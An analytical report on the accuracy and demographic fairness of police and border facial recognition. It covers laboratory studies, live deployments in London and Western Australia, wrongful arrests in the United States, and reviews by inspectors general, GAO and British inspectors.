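*Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) degraded computer-generated faces to test the common assumption that blurred images cause false matches. The paper says that false matches and missed matches both increase with degradation and fall disproportionately on marginalised racial and gender groups. But it also says that false matches are most likely when an image looks ideal, and that the highest false match rates were about a twentieth of the highest miss rates.

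These statements are hard to reconcile fully, but a plausible reason for the peak at good quality is that blur removes the detail that makes the software score two faces as similar, as well as the detail that identifies a person, so fewer scores reach the threshold. This protection disappears if the police search without a threshold, because a blurred probe image then returns a list of strangers like any other. Outsiders who lack police photos can use synthetic faces instead, but a generator that produces too little variety among Black women, for example, would itself create a disparity.

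*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), which the US Department of Homeland Security funded, concludes that the share of the software's mistakes that reviewers catch depends on the algorithm and its security configuration. This contradicts the other assumption, that the share is fixed. One likely explanation is that a better algorithm or a stricter threshold leaves only false matches between people who look alike. If so, an agency that upgrades its software has to test its reviewers again, because they may be less effective than before.

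### What outsiders cannot get at

The biggest limitation of these studies is their photos. The Federation of American Scientists notes that researchers have no large collection of images taken in difficult conditions, with known identities and demographic labels. They use what is available, such as parliamentary portraits, celebrity pictures from the web, or MORPH's mugshots, which date from the mid-2000s or earlier. They have no access to police databases, so they can't measure how the mix of people in a force's database affects its errors.

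Licence terms limit what researchers can do with the software. Krishnapriya and colleagues could not name the two commercial products they tested, so a police force that owned one of them could not tell that the results applied to it. Raji and colleagues list other barriers, including paywalls, legal threats and terms of service that prohibit testing. Clearview AI, which sells searches of billions of photos from the web, subpoenaed civil society groups that had scrutinised it.

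Products that run on a vendor's servers are hard for outsiders to examine. Amazon dismissed the 2019 follow-up study partly because it had tested a version of Rekognition from before a November update. The company also said that nobody could download Rekognition to test it elsewhere, which ruled out NIST's usual method. Amazon kept its list of Rekognition customers secret. The public learned how the Oregon sheriff's office ran its searches only because reporters asked and the ACLU obtained documents under freedom of information law.

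### Proposed remedies

Raji and colleagues looked at how auditing works in other fields, such as finance, medicine and environmental protection. They found that all the audit systems they surveyed give auditors some access to confidential information, and they call the lack of it the most significant weakness in AI auditing. They propose mediated access, in which vetted auditors can run a system without seeing its inner workings, and cite NIST's vendor test as an example. For police face recognition, this would solve only part of the problem, because the vendor controls the software but the police hold the photos and choose the threshold. NPL had access to both, but through official channels.

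Raji and colleagues also propose an oversight board to set standards and monitor auditors. A regulator would choose the auditors, or a central fund would pay them. The evidence for independent payment is strong. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them instead of the companies they inspected. Raji and colleagues would open accreditation to journalists, law firms and campaign groups as well as academics. They would enter every audit report in a register and make summaries available to the public or to people whose requests have been vetted.

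A register would make it harder for vendors to exploit a favourable result. Clearview advertised that its product was "100% accurate across all demographic groups" when tested by the ACLU's method. A test the size of the one on Congress could not support that claim, because it included only about 107 people of colour. By the rule of three, even a perfect score would be consistent with a false positive rate of nearly 3% for them.

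The last proposal is a national system for reporting incidents, modelled on those for drug side effects and aviation safety, so that auditors know where to look. Raji and colleagues warn that people in poor and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain about some public services. People whom the police wrongly question may also never find out that a face recognition search led officers to them.

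## Records of live use and wrongful arrests

Police forces publish figures on their use of face recognition, and lawsuits and journalists have exposed some wrongful arrests. These records describe real crowds and real suspects, which laboratory tests cannot. But unlike a tester, who knows every volunteer's identity, police usually learn who someone is only if an officer stops them and checks.

### What a deployment record leaves out

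A force usually can't go back and look for people its live cameras missed. London's Metropolitan Police immediately deletes the biometric data of people who do not match the watchlist, and police in Western Australia pixelated their faces and saved no images. These rules protect privacy, but they prevent an auditor from counting misses or working out the ethnic make-up of the crowd. The footage Essex Police replayed in Southend was an exception.

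A police force can count some misses by putting its own people on a watchlist. During its trials of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019, the Metropolitan Police kept a separate "blue" watchlist of officers, technical staff and others involved, and used it to monitor the system. If one of them passed the camera without an alert, the police knew the system had missed someone. This is a useful check, but the people on such a list may differ from wanted people in age, ethnicity and photo quality.

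Data on ethnicity are weak even for people who trigger an alert. British police use an identity code that records how an officer perceives someone's ethnicity, and some watchlist entries in the London trials had no code. If officers decide not to stop a person, they can judge ethnicity only from the camera image.

### Forty-two alerts in London

The best account of what happens after an alert is *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019). The two University of Essex researchers observed the last six of the force's ten trials from the control rooms and on the street. The watchlists held between 306 and 2,401 people. The system produced 46 alerts, and the researchers analysed 42, leaving out three that came before officers were in position and one that duplicated an earlier match.

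| What happened after the alert | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Officers rejected the match without an identity check | 16 |
| Officers tried to stop the person but failed, usually because of the crowd | 4 |
| An identity check showed that it was the wrong person | 14 |
| An identity check showed that it was the right person | 8 |

People have drawn very different error rates from these trials.

| What counts as an error | Divided by | Error rate |
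|---|---|---|
| An identity check showed the wrong person | 22 identity checks | 64% |
| Officers rejected the match | 42 alerts | 38% |
| No identity check confirmed the match | 42 alerts | 81% |
| A false alert, as the police counted them | Faces scanned | About 0.1% |

The 81% figure drew the most press attention. Biometric Update's *Stakeholders split on London police use of public facial recognition* quotes a member of parliament who said the technology was "wrong four out of five times", and contrasts this with the police's own error rate of roughly one in 1,000. Both figures are defensible, because the first measures false alerts as a share of all alerts and the second measures them as a share of all faces scanned.

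But 81% is an upper limit, because it counts all 20 unchecked alerts as mistakes. If all 20 had been correct, only 33% of the alerts would have been wrong. The true figure is probably much closer to 81%, since some of the rejected matches paired people who clearly differed in age, sex or race. Fussey and Murray avoid the term "false positive" for this reason and report only the matches that an identity check confirmed or disproved. Their 64% is the most useful figure for judging the stops, because it is the share of people stopped after an alert who turned out to be the wrong person.

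The same data roughly measure how well human reviewers caught errors in the field. If all 16 rejected matches were wrong, officers caught 16 of the 30 to 34 false alerts, or about half. They stopped the wrong person 14 times. Fussey and Murray call the officers' judgement "extremely unreliable" and describe a presumption in favour of intervening. The numbers are small, and the force has since changed its software and procedures.

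Even a correct match did not always justify the stop. Staff had to assemble each watchlist by hand from several databases, sometimes from screenshots of custody photos, and the information went out of date. The system flagged some people over serious offences that the courts had already dealt with, and officers then arrested them for lesser offences that would probably not have put them on the list. These alerts count as successes in accuracy figures because the system identified the right person.

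### Ten false alerts in a year

The Metropolitan Police now reports far fewer errors. According to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, the force scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025. Ten people triggered false alerts, and 962 arrests followed deployments. The 2025 report with these figures was still the newest annual report on the force's website in November 2026. In a later statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the force gives 12 false alerts for "last year". The two periods may overlap, so the increase from ten to 12 does not establish a trend.

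Deployment records cited by SW Londoner show that false alerts fell from 87.5% of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The fall is too large to be due to chance, but the 2020 figure is less reliable because it could come from as few as eight alerts, seven of them false. Better software may explain only part of the fall, since camera locations and watchlists also affect the share of alerts that are false.

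Eight of the ten people with false alerts in 2024–25 were Black. The campaign group Big Brother Watch called this disturbing. The force replied that the sample was very small and that any demographic imbalances were "not statistically significant".

Whether that is right depends on how many of the three million faces belonged to Black people, which nobody recorded. In the 2021 census, 13.5% of Londoners were Black, but the share is much higher in some areas where the police use the cameras. The table shows how likely a result this uneven would be if everyone who passed the cameras had the same chance of a false alert.

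| Assumed share of passers-by who were Black | Chance that at least eight of ten false alerts involve Black people | Risk for a Black passer-by compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| 13.5% | 1 in 260,000 | 26 times |
| 25% | 1 in 2,400 | 12 times |
| 40% | 1 in 80 | 6 times |
| 50% | 1 in 18 | 4 times |

By this test, the imbalance stops being significant at the usual 5% level only if about half of the passers-by were Black, which is unlikely across a year of deployments in London. The force may have made a different comparison, for example with the ethnic mix of everyone who triggered an alert, but that would not measure the risk of walking past the camera.

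The imbalance is therefore probably real, but the record can't show what caused it. The software may give higher scores to pairs of Black faces, or the watchlist may contain many Black people and so more potential lookalikes for Black passers-by. Outsiders could begin to separate the two explanations if the force published the ethnic make-up of its watchlists and estimated that of the crowds, for example by having staff count a sample of passers-by.

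The risk to any one person was low. If a quarter of the faces scanned belonged to Black people, about one in 94,000 scans of Black people's faces led to a false alert. Officers did not stop four of the ten people, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each.

A worse case came earlier, in February 2024, when the system wrongly matched Shaun Thompson near London Bridge station. SW Londoner reports that officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents. The software had made an ordinary mistake, which the documents should have settled at once. In a count of false alerts, his case counts the same as an alert that officers dismissed without stopping anybody.

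### Nine false alerts in Western Australia

Police in Western Australia deployed live facial recognition 100 times at 43 locations between 22 June and 31 October 2026. The Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports 1,380,882 faces scanned, 292 alerts and 122 arrests. Nine of the alerts were incorrect. The force puts this at 0.00065% of faces scanned and says it reflects "a high level of system accuracy".

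Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) puts the nine errors at 3.08% of the alerts, a rate nearly 5,000 times as high. The disagreement is the same as in London, but this time the figures needed for both calculations are public.

Before the results came out, the campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia warned that a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce 100 false alarms in a crowd of 100,000, IT Brief Australia reported. The trial's actual rate would have produced fewer than one. The group was right that small rates add up in large crowds, but its example rate was about 150 times the trial's.

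A comparison with London shows why a force should publish both rates.

| | Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | Western Australia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | Over 3 million | 1,380,882 |
| Alerts | 2,077 | 292 |
| False alerts | 10 | 9 |
| False alerts per face | About 1 in 300,000 | 1 in 153,000 |
| False alerts as a share of alerts | 0.5% | 3.1% |

The Australian system made about twice as many errors per face as London's and more than six times as many per alert. The ratios differ mostly because a larger share of the people who walked past London's cameras were on its watchlists, since London had about three times as many alerts per face. Neither ratio shows that one product is better, because the forces may have used different thresholds and watchlists of different sizes.

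The same effect appears within the Australian trial. At the Perth Royal Show, the cameras scanned 223,749 faces and produced 15 alerts, about one for every 15,000 faces. Elsewhere in the trial, there was one for every 4,200. If false alerts were as common per face at the show as in the rest of the trial, one or two of the 15 (about 10%) would have been wrong. An officer should therefore trust an alert less at a family event than in a place where wanted people often pass, even with the same equipment.

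Early results can also be misleading. Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* reported that two of 33 early alerts were incorrect, or 6%. In the rest of the trial, seven of 259 were incorrect, or 2.7%. The system may have improved, but with so few errors, chance alone could explain the change.

A correct alert did not necessarily mean that police had found a fugitive. Half of the 292 alerts identified registered sex offenders, whom officers then "engaged", and another ten led to welfare checks. An accuracy rate doesn't measure whether these encounters were worthwhile policing.

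A trial can have a very low false alert rate and still achieve very little. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that London's rail police spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces. The trial produced one false match, a lower rate per face than in either of the other deployments, but no arrests came directly from the system.

The Australian summary gives no breakdown by ethnicity. The force tells the public that tests by NPL and NIST show "minimal demographic variation in controlled environments". But NPL recruited its volunteers in Britain and had no category for Aboriginal Australians. Aboriginal people are heavily over-represented in the state's prisons, so they are probably over-represented on police alert lists too. The force needs local evidence for them more than for any other group in the state.

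### Who the police choose to scan

Error rates cover what happens after a scan but not who gets scanned, which matters most when an officer picks the person. In the 2025 South Wales Police data that Bot Mutiny summarised, ethnic minority people made up 24% of those whom officers scanned with the phone app, 11% of those arrested and 7% of the local population.

These percentages measure whom officers scanned, not how often the software was wrong. Officers scanned ethnic minority people about 4.2 times as often as White people relative to population, and about 2.6 times as often relative to arrests. With 271 people in the data, the 24% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so chance does not explain the gap.

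A person's risk of a false match depends on both rates:

risk of a false match = chance of being scanned × chance that a scan goes wrong

Suppose the software wrongly matches one person in 1,000, whatever their ethnicity. Ethnic minority residents would still have 4.2 times as many false matches per head, because officers scan them more often. If the software were also twice as likely to wrongly match them, the ratio would be 8.4. Replacing the algorithm could bring the ratio back down to 4.2, but only a change in officers' decisions about whom to scan could lower it further.

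Comparing scans with population can mislead, because many people in a city centre live elsewhere and officers may use the app mainly on people who can't or won't give their names. Arrests better reflect whom the police encounter, but if officers arrest minorities too readily, comparing scans with arrests makes the scanning look fairer than it is. An auditor would need to know why the officer made each scan.

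Live cameras scan everyone who passes, but the police still decide which neighbourhoods to visit and whom to put on the watchlist. The Metropolitan Police has announced a six-month trial of officer-initiated searches for a small number of trained users on the front line and in custody suites. If it records the reason and the person's ethnicity for every scan, including scans that find no match, it will be able to measure each group's risk of being scanned separately from its risk of being falsely matched.

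### Four wrongful arrests in the United States

A false alert from live face recognition on a British street is usually resolved within minutes. The known wrongful arrests in the United States followed retrospective searches, where a detective may build a case for weeks before the suspect learns of it. By then, other evidence can appear to confirm the software's match.

Robert Williams's case was the first to become widely known, through Kashmir Hill's New York Times article *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020). After someone stole watches from a Detroit shop in 2018, a Michigan State Police examiner searched 49 million photos for a face from the shop's security video. The candidates included an old driving licence photo of Williams, which one algorithm ranked only ninth, according to his lawyers at the ACLU. The examiner selected it and sent detectives a report stating that it was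 an investigative lead and not grounds for an arrest.

Detectives then put the photo in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor. She chose Williams, but she had seen the thief only in the same video. Police arrested Williams at his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. The mistake became obvious when he held the picture of the thief next to his own face in the interview room. Prosecutors dropped the case two weeks later.

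Detroit police made a similar mistake in February 2023, when they arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking. Face recognition software had matched a woman in petrol station footage to Woodruff's 2015 mugshot, although a more recent driving licence photo was available. The victim then picked the old mugshot from a photo line-up. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and neither the victim's account nor the footage suggested that the suspect was pregnant. Police held her for about 11 hours, and prosecutors dropped the charges a month later for lack of evidence. The public learned of the case when she sued. Detroit's police chief blamed poor investigative work rather than the technology.

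In New York, a woman reported in February 2025 that a delivery man had exposed himself to her. Police ran an image from a grainy security video through face recognition software, which returned six candidates, all Black men with dreadlocks and facial hair. An examiner chose Trevis Williams, and the victim then identified him in a photo line-up. She had described a man about 5 feet 6 inches tall and weighing 160 pounds, but Williams is 6 feet 2 inches and weighed 230 pounds. Police arrested him in April and held him for more than two days without checking his phone data, which placed him about 12 miles away at the time of the incident. His public defenders obtained the data, and prosecutors dropped the case in July, as the New York Times reported in August.

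Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a fake military identity card to take money from banks. Police in neighbouring West Fargo had run a Clearview AI search, which suggested Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee. A Fargo detective compared the pictures and wrote that Lipps's facial features, build and hair matched the suspect's. US marshals arrested her in July 2025, and she spent more than three months in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota.

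WDAY, a local news outlet, reported that Fargo police first interviewed her in December, after she had been in jail for five months. Her lawyer had obtained bank records showing that she was in Tennessee, more than 1,200 miles away, at the time of the fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges, and she left jail on Christmas Eve. By then she had lost her home and her car.

### Why the checks failed

In all four cases the software suggested an innocent person who resembled the culprit, and in three of them a witness then identified that person in a photo line-up. A witness who guesses in a fair line-up of six photos will choose an innocent suspect about one time in six. But if software has searched millions of photos for someone who looks like the culprit, and the other five people in the line-up look only roughly similar, the witness is much more likely to choose the lookalike. The software and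 the witness are responding to the same resemblance, so their agreement adds little evidence. In Robert Williams's case the identification was even weaker evidence, because the witness had seen only the video that the probe image came from.

A warning on the report does little to prevent this. The detectives in Robert Williams's case could believe they had followed it, since they obtained further evidence before the arrest. A better rule would require evidence that does not depend on the suspect's appearance, such as phone location, bank records or fingerprints. Such records cleared Trevis Williams and Lipps, and existed before their arrests.

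More accurate software would have prevented some of these arrests. But detectives may check its suggestions less carefully if it is nearly always right, and its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

### Eleven known cases and no rate

Nobody keeps an official count. In *Arrested by AI* (2025), Washington Post reporters counted eight people whom US police had wrongly arrested after a face recognition search, seven of them Black. The cases of Trevis Williams, Lipps and Robert Dillon, a Florida man, have since come to light, bringing the total to at least 11 people, eight Black and three White. Some lists are longer because they include arrests that followed searches by shops or casinos. In Dillon's case, police reportedly had a "93% match", a score that is easy to mistake for a 93% chance of guilt.

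Black people are about 14% of the US population and 73% of these cases. This is a serious disparity in known harm, but it does not show how much more often the software errs on Black people, because the police may also search for them more often. Detroit, where three of the 11 arrests happened, all of Black people, is an extreme example. Vice reported that Detroit police used face recognition 70 times in the first half of 2020, and that the person in the probe image was Black in 68 of those searches. With that mix of searches, nearly all wrongful arrests would involve Black people even if the algorithm had the same error rate for every group.

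The national numbers are also small. If half of all US police searches were for Black suspects, an algorithm with equal error rates would produce at least eight Black people among 11 wrongful arrests about 11% of the time. If the share were a quarter, this would happen about 0.12% of the time. No one publishes the national share, so the 11 cases don't show whether error rates were unequal. Laboratory tests are much better evidence that many algorithms have unequal false match rates.

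The count is also weak evidence of how common wrongful arrests are. It includes only the cases that became public, usually because the person had an alibi and a lawyer or reporter who pursued the case. It omits people who plead guilty to avoid months in jail and people whose lawyers never learn that the case began with a face recognition search. Supporters of the technology can point out that 11 is tiny compared with the number of searches US police have run over the same years, but that comparison leaves out undiscovered cases, whose number could be close to zero or many times the number of known ones.

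To calculate a rate, police would have to log every search, recording the apparent ethnicity of the person in the probe image, the candidate they pursued and the outcome of the case. Defendants would also need to know that a search took place, since in these four cases the accused and their lawyers found most of the evidence that the police had missed.

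## Reviews by inspectors general, auditors and regulators

Official reviewers can demand the search logs, test results and case files that journalists and defence lawyers have to sue for or find by luck. They could use these records to measure how often police and border systems make mistakes about each demographic group, but they have rarely done so. In most reviews, they check whether an agency followed its rules, and an agency can follow all of them while its software wrongly matches one group ten times as often as another.

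### What reviewers can demand and what they can order

Inspectors general work inside the government but independently of the managers whose work they examine. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can read the department's records and interview its staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) does similar work for Congress across all federal agencies. New York City's Department of Investigation includes an inspector general for the city's police. In England and Wales, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS) inspects police forces.

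These bodies publish recommendations and the agency replies, but none of them can order an agency to switch a system off. The city law that created New York's office also requires it to publish an update on its earlier reports every year. The NYC Department of Investigation's *OIG-NYPD Issues Twelfth Annual Report on 26 Publicly Issued Reports* (2026) covers 25 public reports and one statement of findings.

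The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has more power because it can impose fines and order an organisation to stop using personal data in a particular way. *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the ICO gave the Metropolitan Police a reprimand and an enforcement notice over privacy failings linked to Auror, a platform for sharing reports of retail crime. The case did not concern face recognition errors. The ICO's audits of police face recognition have produced recommendations.

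Reviewers seldom run the software themselves. At best they analyse results that the agency has already collected, or find out that it has none.

### Airport departures: 98% or 85%

One review did analyse results: the DHS inspector general's *Progress Made, but CBP Faces Challenges Implementing a Biometric Capability* (2018). It examined a 2017 pilot in which US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the border agency within DHS, used face recognition on departing passengers at nine airports. A camera at the gate photographed each passenger, and the software compared the photo with government pictures of the people booked on that flight.

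The technology could match 98% of passengers at the gate, but CBP confirmed the identity of only 85% of all passengers processed. If the 98% refers to passengers whose photos the software actually tried to match, the loss divides up like this for every 1,000 passengers:

| Outcome | Passengers |
|---|---|
| The software matched the photo | 850 |
| The software tried and failed | about 17 |
| The system never got as far as a match attempt | about 133 |

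Nearly nine in ten of the unconfirmed passengers were therefore missed before the matching stage. The inspectors blamed unreliable networks, a lack of dedicated staff and flight delays that left too little time for boarding. A perfect algorithm would have raised the confirmation rate from 85% to about 87%. The volunteer tests in Maryland had the same pattern of weak photo capture and strong matching.

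DHS OIG also found that CBP could not consistently match passengers of certain ages and nationalities, and traced this to missing or poor digital images. The review is unusual in reporting differences between groups in a system that was processing real travellers.

Comparing nationalities gives only weak evidence about the algorithm, though, because nationality affects which photos the government holds. A foreign visitor may have had a picture taken for a visa and another at each arrival, while a US citizen who rarely travels may have only an old passport photo. A gap between nationalities could come entirely from these photos. CBP could have checked by giving the software one photo of similar age and quality for every passenger and running the comparisons again. Nationality is also a poor stand-in for race, since US citizens include people of every race.

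The match rates reflect how often the software misses a correct match, the error for which NIST found the smaller demographic gaps. They don't measure how often the software would let someone board with another person's documents.

### Two later reviews of the airports

By 2020 CBP and its airline partners were using the system at 27 airports. In *Facial Recognition* (2020), GAO reported that in CBP's own test the previous year, the technology exceeded its accuracy goals and correctly identified over 90% of travellers. CBP missed its goal of photographing 97% of travellers because airlines did not consistently take everyone's picture. As in the inspector general's review two years earlier, the weak point was the step before matching.

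GAO also found that CBP monitored performance but had no alert to tell officials when it fell below the minimum. Even an alert based on the overall rate could miss a demographic gap. Suppose a new camera at one airport starts missing 10% of darker-skinned travellers, who make up a tenth of its passengers. The overall rate would drop by only about one percentage point, which might not trigger the alert. An alert would have to track each group separately, and CBP would need to know each traveller's group.

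Most of GAO's criticism concerned privacy. Notices telling travellers about face recognition were sometimes missing or out of date. CBP had more than 20 airline partners but had audited only one to see whether it followed CBP's rules on passengers' photos. GAO did not itself measure error rates by demographic group.

The inspector general reviewed the subject again in *CBP Complied with Facial Recognition Policies to Identify International Travelers at Airports* (2022), and concluded that officers followed CBP's procedures for resolving discrepancies between the software's results and travellers' documents.

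The 2022 review's finding of compliance is useful because a traveller whom the software fails to match depends on the officers. It shows that they handled discrepancies in the approved way, but not whether some groups had to go through the procedure more often than others. The 2018 review reached a less favourable verdict but contains more information about the technology.

### Mobile Fortify and the move from the gate to the street

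The airport reviews cover a system that compares each face with a short list of possible matches. Immigration officers now also use Mobile Fortify, a phone app that scans the faces of people they meet on the street. The news site 404 Media revealed the app in June 2025 and reported that it searches about 200 million images. DHS later named NEC as the vendor.

The risk varies greatly with the size of the database. The Home Office's worst-case figure for British live cameras corresponds to a false match rate of about one in 60 million. For illustration only, the table applies that rate to the approximate formula for searches.

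| Search | Photos compared | Chance of at least one false match |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers on one flight | 300 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Watchlist for a live camera | 10,000 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Mobile Fortify's reported database | 200 million | 96% |

The real figure for the app may be far lower. NIST found in 2019 that the false positive identification rate of NEC's search algorithm stayed roughly constant as the database grew, which the formula does not account for. DHS could also use a stricter threshold, though this would cause more misses. The airport results cannot show whether the figure is lower, because airport gates never run a search of this size. Street photos are also likely to be worse than gate photos, because travellers at a gate stop and look at the camera.

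The app is known to have failed at least once. 404 Media reported in January 2026 that an officer had scanned a woman twice after an arrest in Oregon and that the app had returned two different names, so at least one was wrong. One case is not enough to estimate an error rate, but the mistake was visible only because the officer scanned her again.

How officers treat a match matters just as much. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said that immigration officials had described a match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. Under British and American police rules, a match is a lead that needs other evidence. If Thompson's account is right, an immigration officer could let the app's match override other evidence, including a birth certificate.

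People cannot decline a scan, according to an internal DHS document that 404 Media obtained, and the department keeps the photos for 15 years, including those of US citizens. Critics therefore object to the app even if it makes few mistakes. Officers also choose whom to scan, so some groups may be scanned more than others, a concern that the South Wales phone app also raises.

In February 2026 the DHS inspector general opened an audit with the stated aim of examining how the department collects, shares and protects biometric data. The auditors could do all of this without learning how often Mobile Fortify names the wrong person. To find out, they would need a sample of scans, the identity that officers eventually established for each person, and each person's demographic group. The sample would have to include scans that led to no arrest, or it would miss people whom officers wrongly suspected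 and then released.

### The FBI's untested false positives

GAO's clearest finding about accuracy is that a figure was missing. *Face Recognition Technology* (2016) examined the FBI's photo system, which then held about 30 million pictures. Police forces could submit a probe image and get back a list of two to 50 candidates.

Before introducing the system, the FBI tested how often a list of 50 candidates included the right person. The rate was 86%, just above the required 85%. The FBI did not test shorter lists, which would include the right person less often. Its test database also held fewer than a million photos, and misses tend to increase in larger databases. The rate in ordinary use was therefore probably lower than 86%.

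The FBI had not measured false positives. Officials argued that the concept did not apply because the system produced investigative leads and did not identify anyone. GAO disagreed and recommended testing both the hit rate and the false positive rate for every permitted list length.

The FBI was partly right, because testing a system that always returns 50 people would only confirm that its false positive identification rate is 100%. In 100 searches for people who are in the database, such a system returns 5,000 candidates. If each person has one photo there, only about 86 of those candidates are correct, so more than 98% are someone else.

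But this makes it more important to measure how accurately people review the candidates. The FBI's specialists reviewed candidates before passing one or two to an agent, while outside police forces reviewed the list themselves. The FBI could have given both kinds of reviewer lists that did not contain the right person and counted how often they chose somebody anyway. Repeating this with probe images of different demographic groups would have shown whether reviewers made mistakes more often for some groups than for others. Such a test is needed even if the output is called a lead, because the wrongful arrests in Detroit and New York also began with leads.

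The FBI also searched photo systems belonging to states and other federal agencies. GAO found that the FBI had not assessed the accuracy of those systems either. Even a thorough test of the FBI's own software would have covered only some of the searches its agents relied on. GAO's review contained no error rates by race or sex.

### Federal users without records or training

Reviewers cannot calculate an error rate if an agency does not know that its staff are running searches. In *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), GAO asked federal agencies with law enforcement officers about their use of face recognition systems owned by others, such as state databases and commercial services. Fourteen agencies said their staff used such systems, but 13 of the 14 did not keep full, up-to-date information on which ones.

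One agency told GAO that its employees did not use outside systems. It then polled them and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches. If GAO had accepted the first answer, it would have recorded no use, and nobody would have looked for errors.

GAO's next large review, *Facial Recognition Services* (2023), covered seven agencies in DHS and the Department of Justice, including the FBI and CBP. All seven had begun using commercial or non-profit services without requiring any training in face recognition. Their staff ran about 60,000 searches while no training was required. By April 2023, only two agencies had introduced a training requirement.

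The FBI had told some of its own officials that staff had to complete training before using Clearview AI, but in practice it only recommended the course. Ten of the 196 people with access had taken it, so the written account of the safeguard was wrong for about 95% of users. GAO could discover this only by comparing the policy with training records, the kind of check that procedural reviews do best.

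GAO's finding does not show that federal searches were inaccurate, though it is often quoted as evidence that they were. GAO did not compare trained and untrained users. Training may help people reject blurred photos or look for independent evidence, but the experiments on volunteers suggest that just telling people to ignore the algorithm's answer has little effect. An agency that put everyone through a short course would satisfy the auditors but might still make as many mistakes as before.

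### New York's missing supervisor checks

The New York police department requires a supervisor to check face recognition results. In November 2026, the city's inspector general for the police published a review of about 26,000 searches. About a third of them, roughly 8,700, reportedly lacked the required check. The headline of *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, calls all 26,000 "unchecked", about three times the reported number.

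The review answered a question that campaigners had long been asking. In August 2025, the Legal Aid Society, the city's main provider of public defenders, sent the inspector general a letter, *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), asking for an investigation. The New York Times reported Trevis Williams's wrongful arrest the same month.

A search without a supervisor's check may still have produced a correct match, and the proportion of missing checks doesn't show how much difference those checks would have made. They would have made little difference if supervisors approve nearly everything, but if supervisors catch many bad candidates, thousands of searches went ahead without a valuable protection.

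The same records could help decide between them. If 0.5% of the roughly 17,300 checked searches and 1% of the 8,700 unchecked ones had led police to the wrong person, there would be about 87 such cases in each group, and a difference in rates that large would almost never arise by chance. Officers may skip the check in urgent or apparently obvious cases, so the comparison would not be a proper experiment, but it would still be the first evidence from real searches of whether the safeguard works. To look for demographic gaps, the inspector general would also need the apparent race and sex of the person in each probe image.

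The police department also writes the rules that the reviewers apply. NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), the February version of its policy, has new wording on data retention and on withdrawing access from staff who no longer need it. An addendum from November 2023 concerns a section on disparate impacts. The law behind these policies, as the city council passed it in 2020, requires the police to describe the policy's unequal effects on protected groups. It does not require them to report the software's error rates, so the department can publish a complete policy without testing for them.

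The inspector general had reviewed those disclosures before, in the NYC Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (2022). That report examined what the police had told the public in response to the law, which covers all their surveillance technology. The 2026 review is a clear step forward because it checks thousands of actual searches against a rule.

### British inspectors and the human safeguard

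The British review was more directly connected to demographic error. After NPL found that the Police National Database software had much higher false positive rates for Black and Asian people, the Home Office asked HMICFRS to inspect, with help from the Forensic Science Regulator. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the NPL test said police were confident that training and working practices protected the public from the bias. The inspection could test whether they did.

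In November 2026, HMICFRS reported on police forces and the National Crime Agency, which deals with serious and organised crime. As Bot Mutiny recounts, some investigators "didn't know that [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did not make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied on the results so heavily that they took inappropriate action.

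This is a serious problem for the Home Office's position. If the software is more likely to return innocent people from ethnic minorities, the safeguard has to work every time, and the inspectors found officers who did not know it existed. But "a small number of cases" could mean that a few officers in a large sample made mistakes, or that the inspectors looked at few cases and found problems in many of them, so we can't tell from it how common the problem was.

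CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) cites the inspection's figure of 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. The 74% counts searches whether or not any of the returned faces was correct, so it is not a success rate.

If every search for someone in the database returned at least one candidate, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) needed to produce the 74% would depend on how many of the people searched for were in the database:

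| Share of people searched for who were in the database | FPIR that would produce the 74% |
|---|---|
| 74% | 0% |
| 70% | 13% |
| 50% | 48% |
| 25% | 65% |

The same statistic could therefore come from a system that never returns a stranger when the person searched for is not in the database, or from one that does so two times out of three. Inspectors could narrow the range by following a random sample of searches to the end of each investigation. They would not always learn who was in the picture, but a few hundred solved cases would be far more informative than the total number of searches.

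The inspectors also repeated that the algorithm is more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. That agrees with NPL's tests, but the inspection did not add a new error rate for any group. Alongside this finding, CaraComp cites a much more dramatic figure from research covered by the Federation of American Scientists. One leading system produced false positives 358 times as often for West African women older than 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. These groups match those in NIST's one-to-one tests. The ratio compares the highest and lowest rates among many small groups, and it does not describe the software British police use for searches.

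The inspectors' most important finding for anyone who wants to measure errors later may be that police forces did not always log their searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of how. Forces had also kept custody photos that they should have deleted. A search can still wrongly return the people in those photos, and if police have arrested one group more often without charge, that group probably has more such photos on file.

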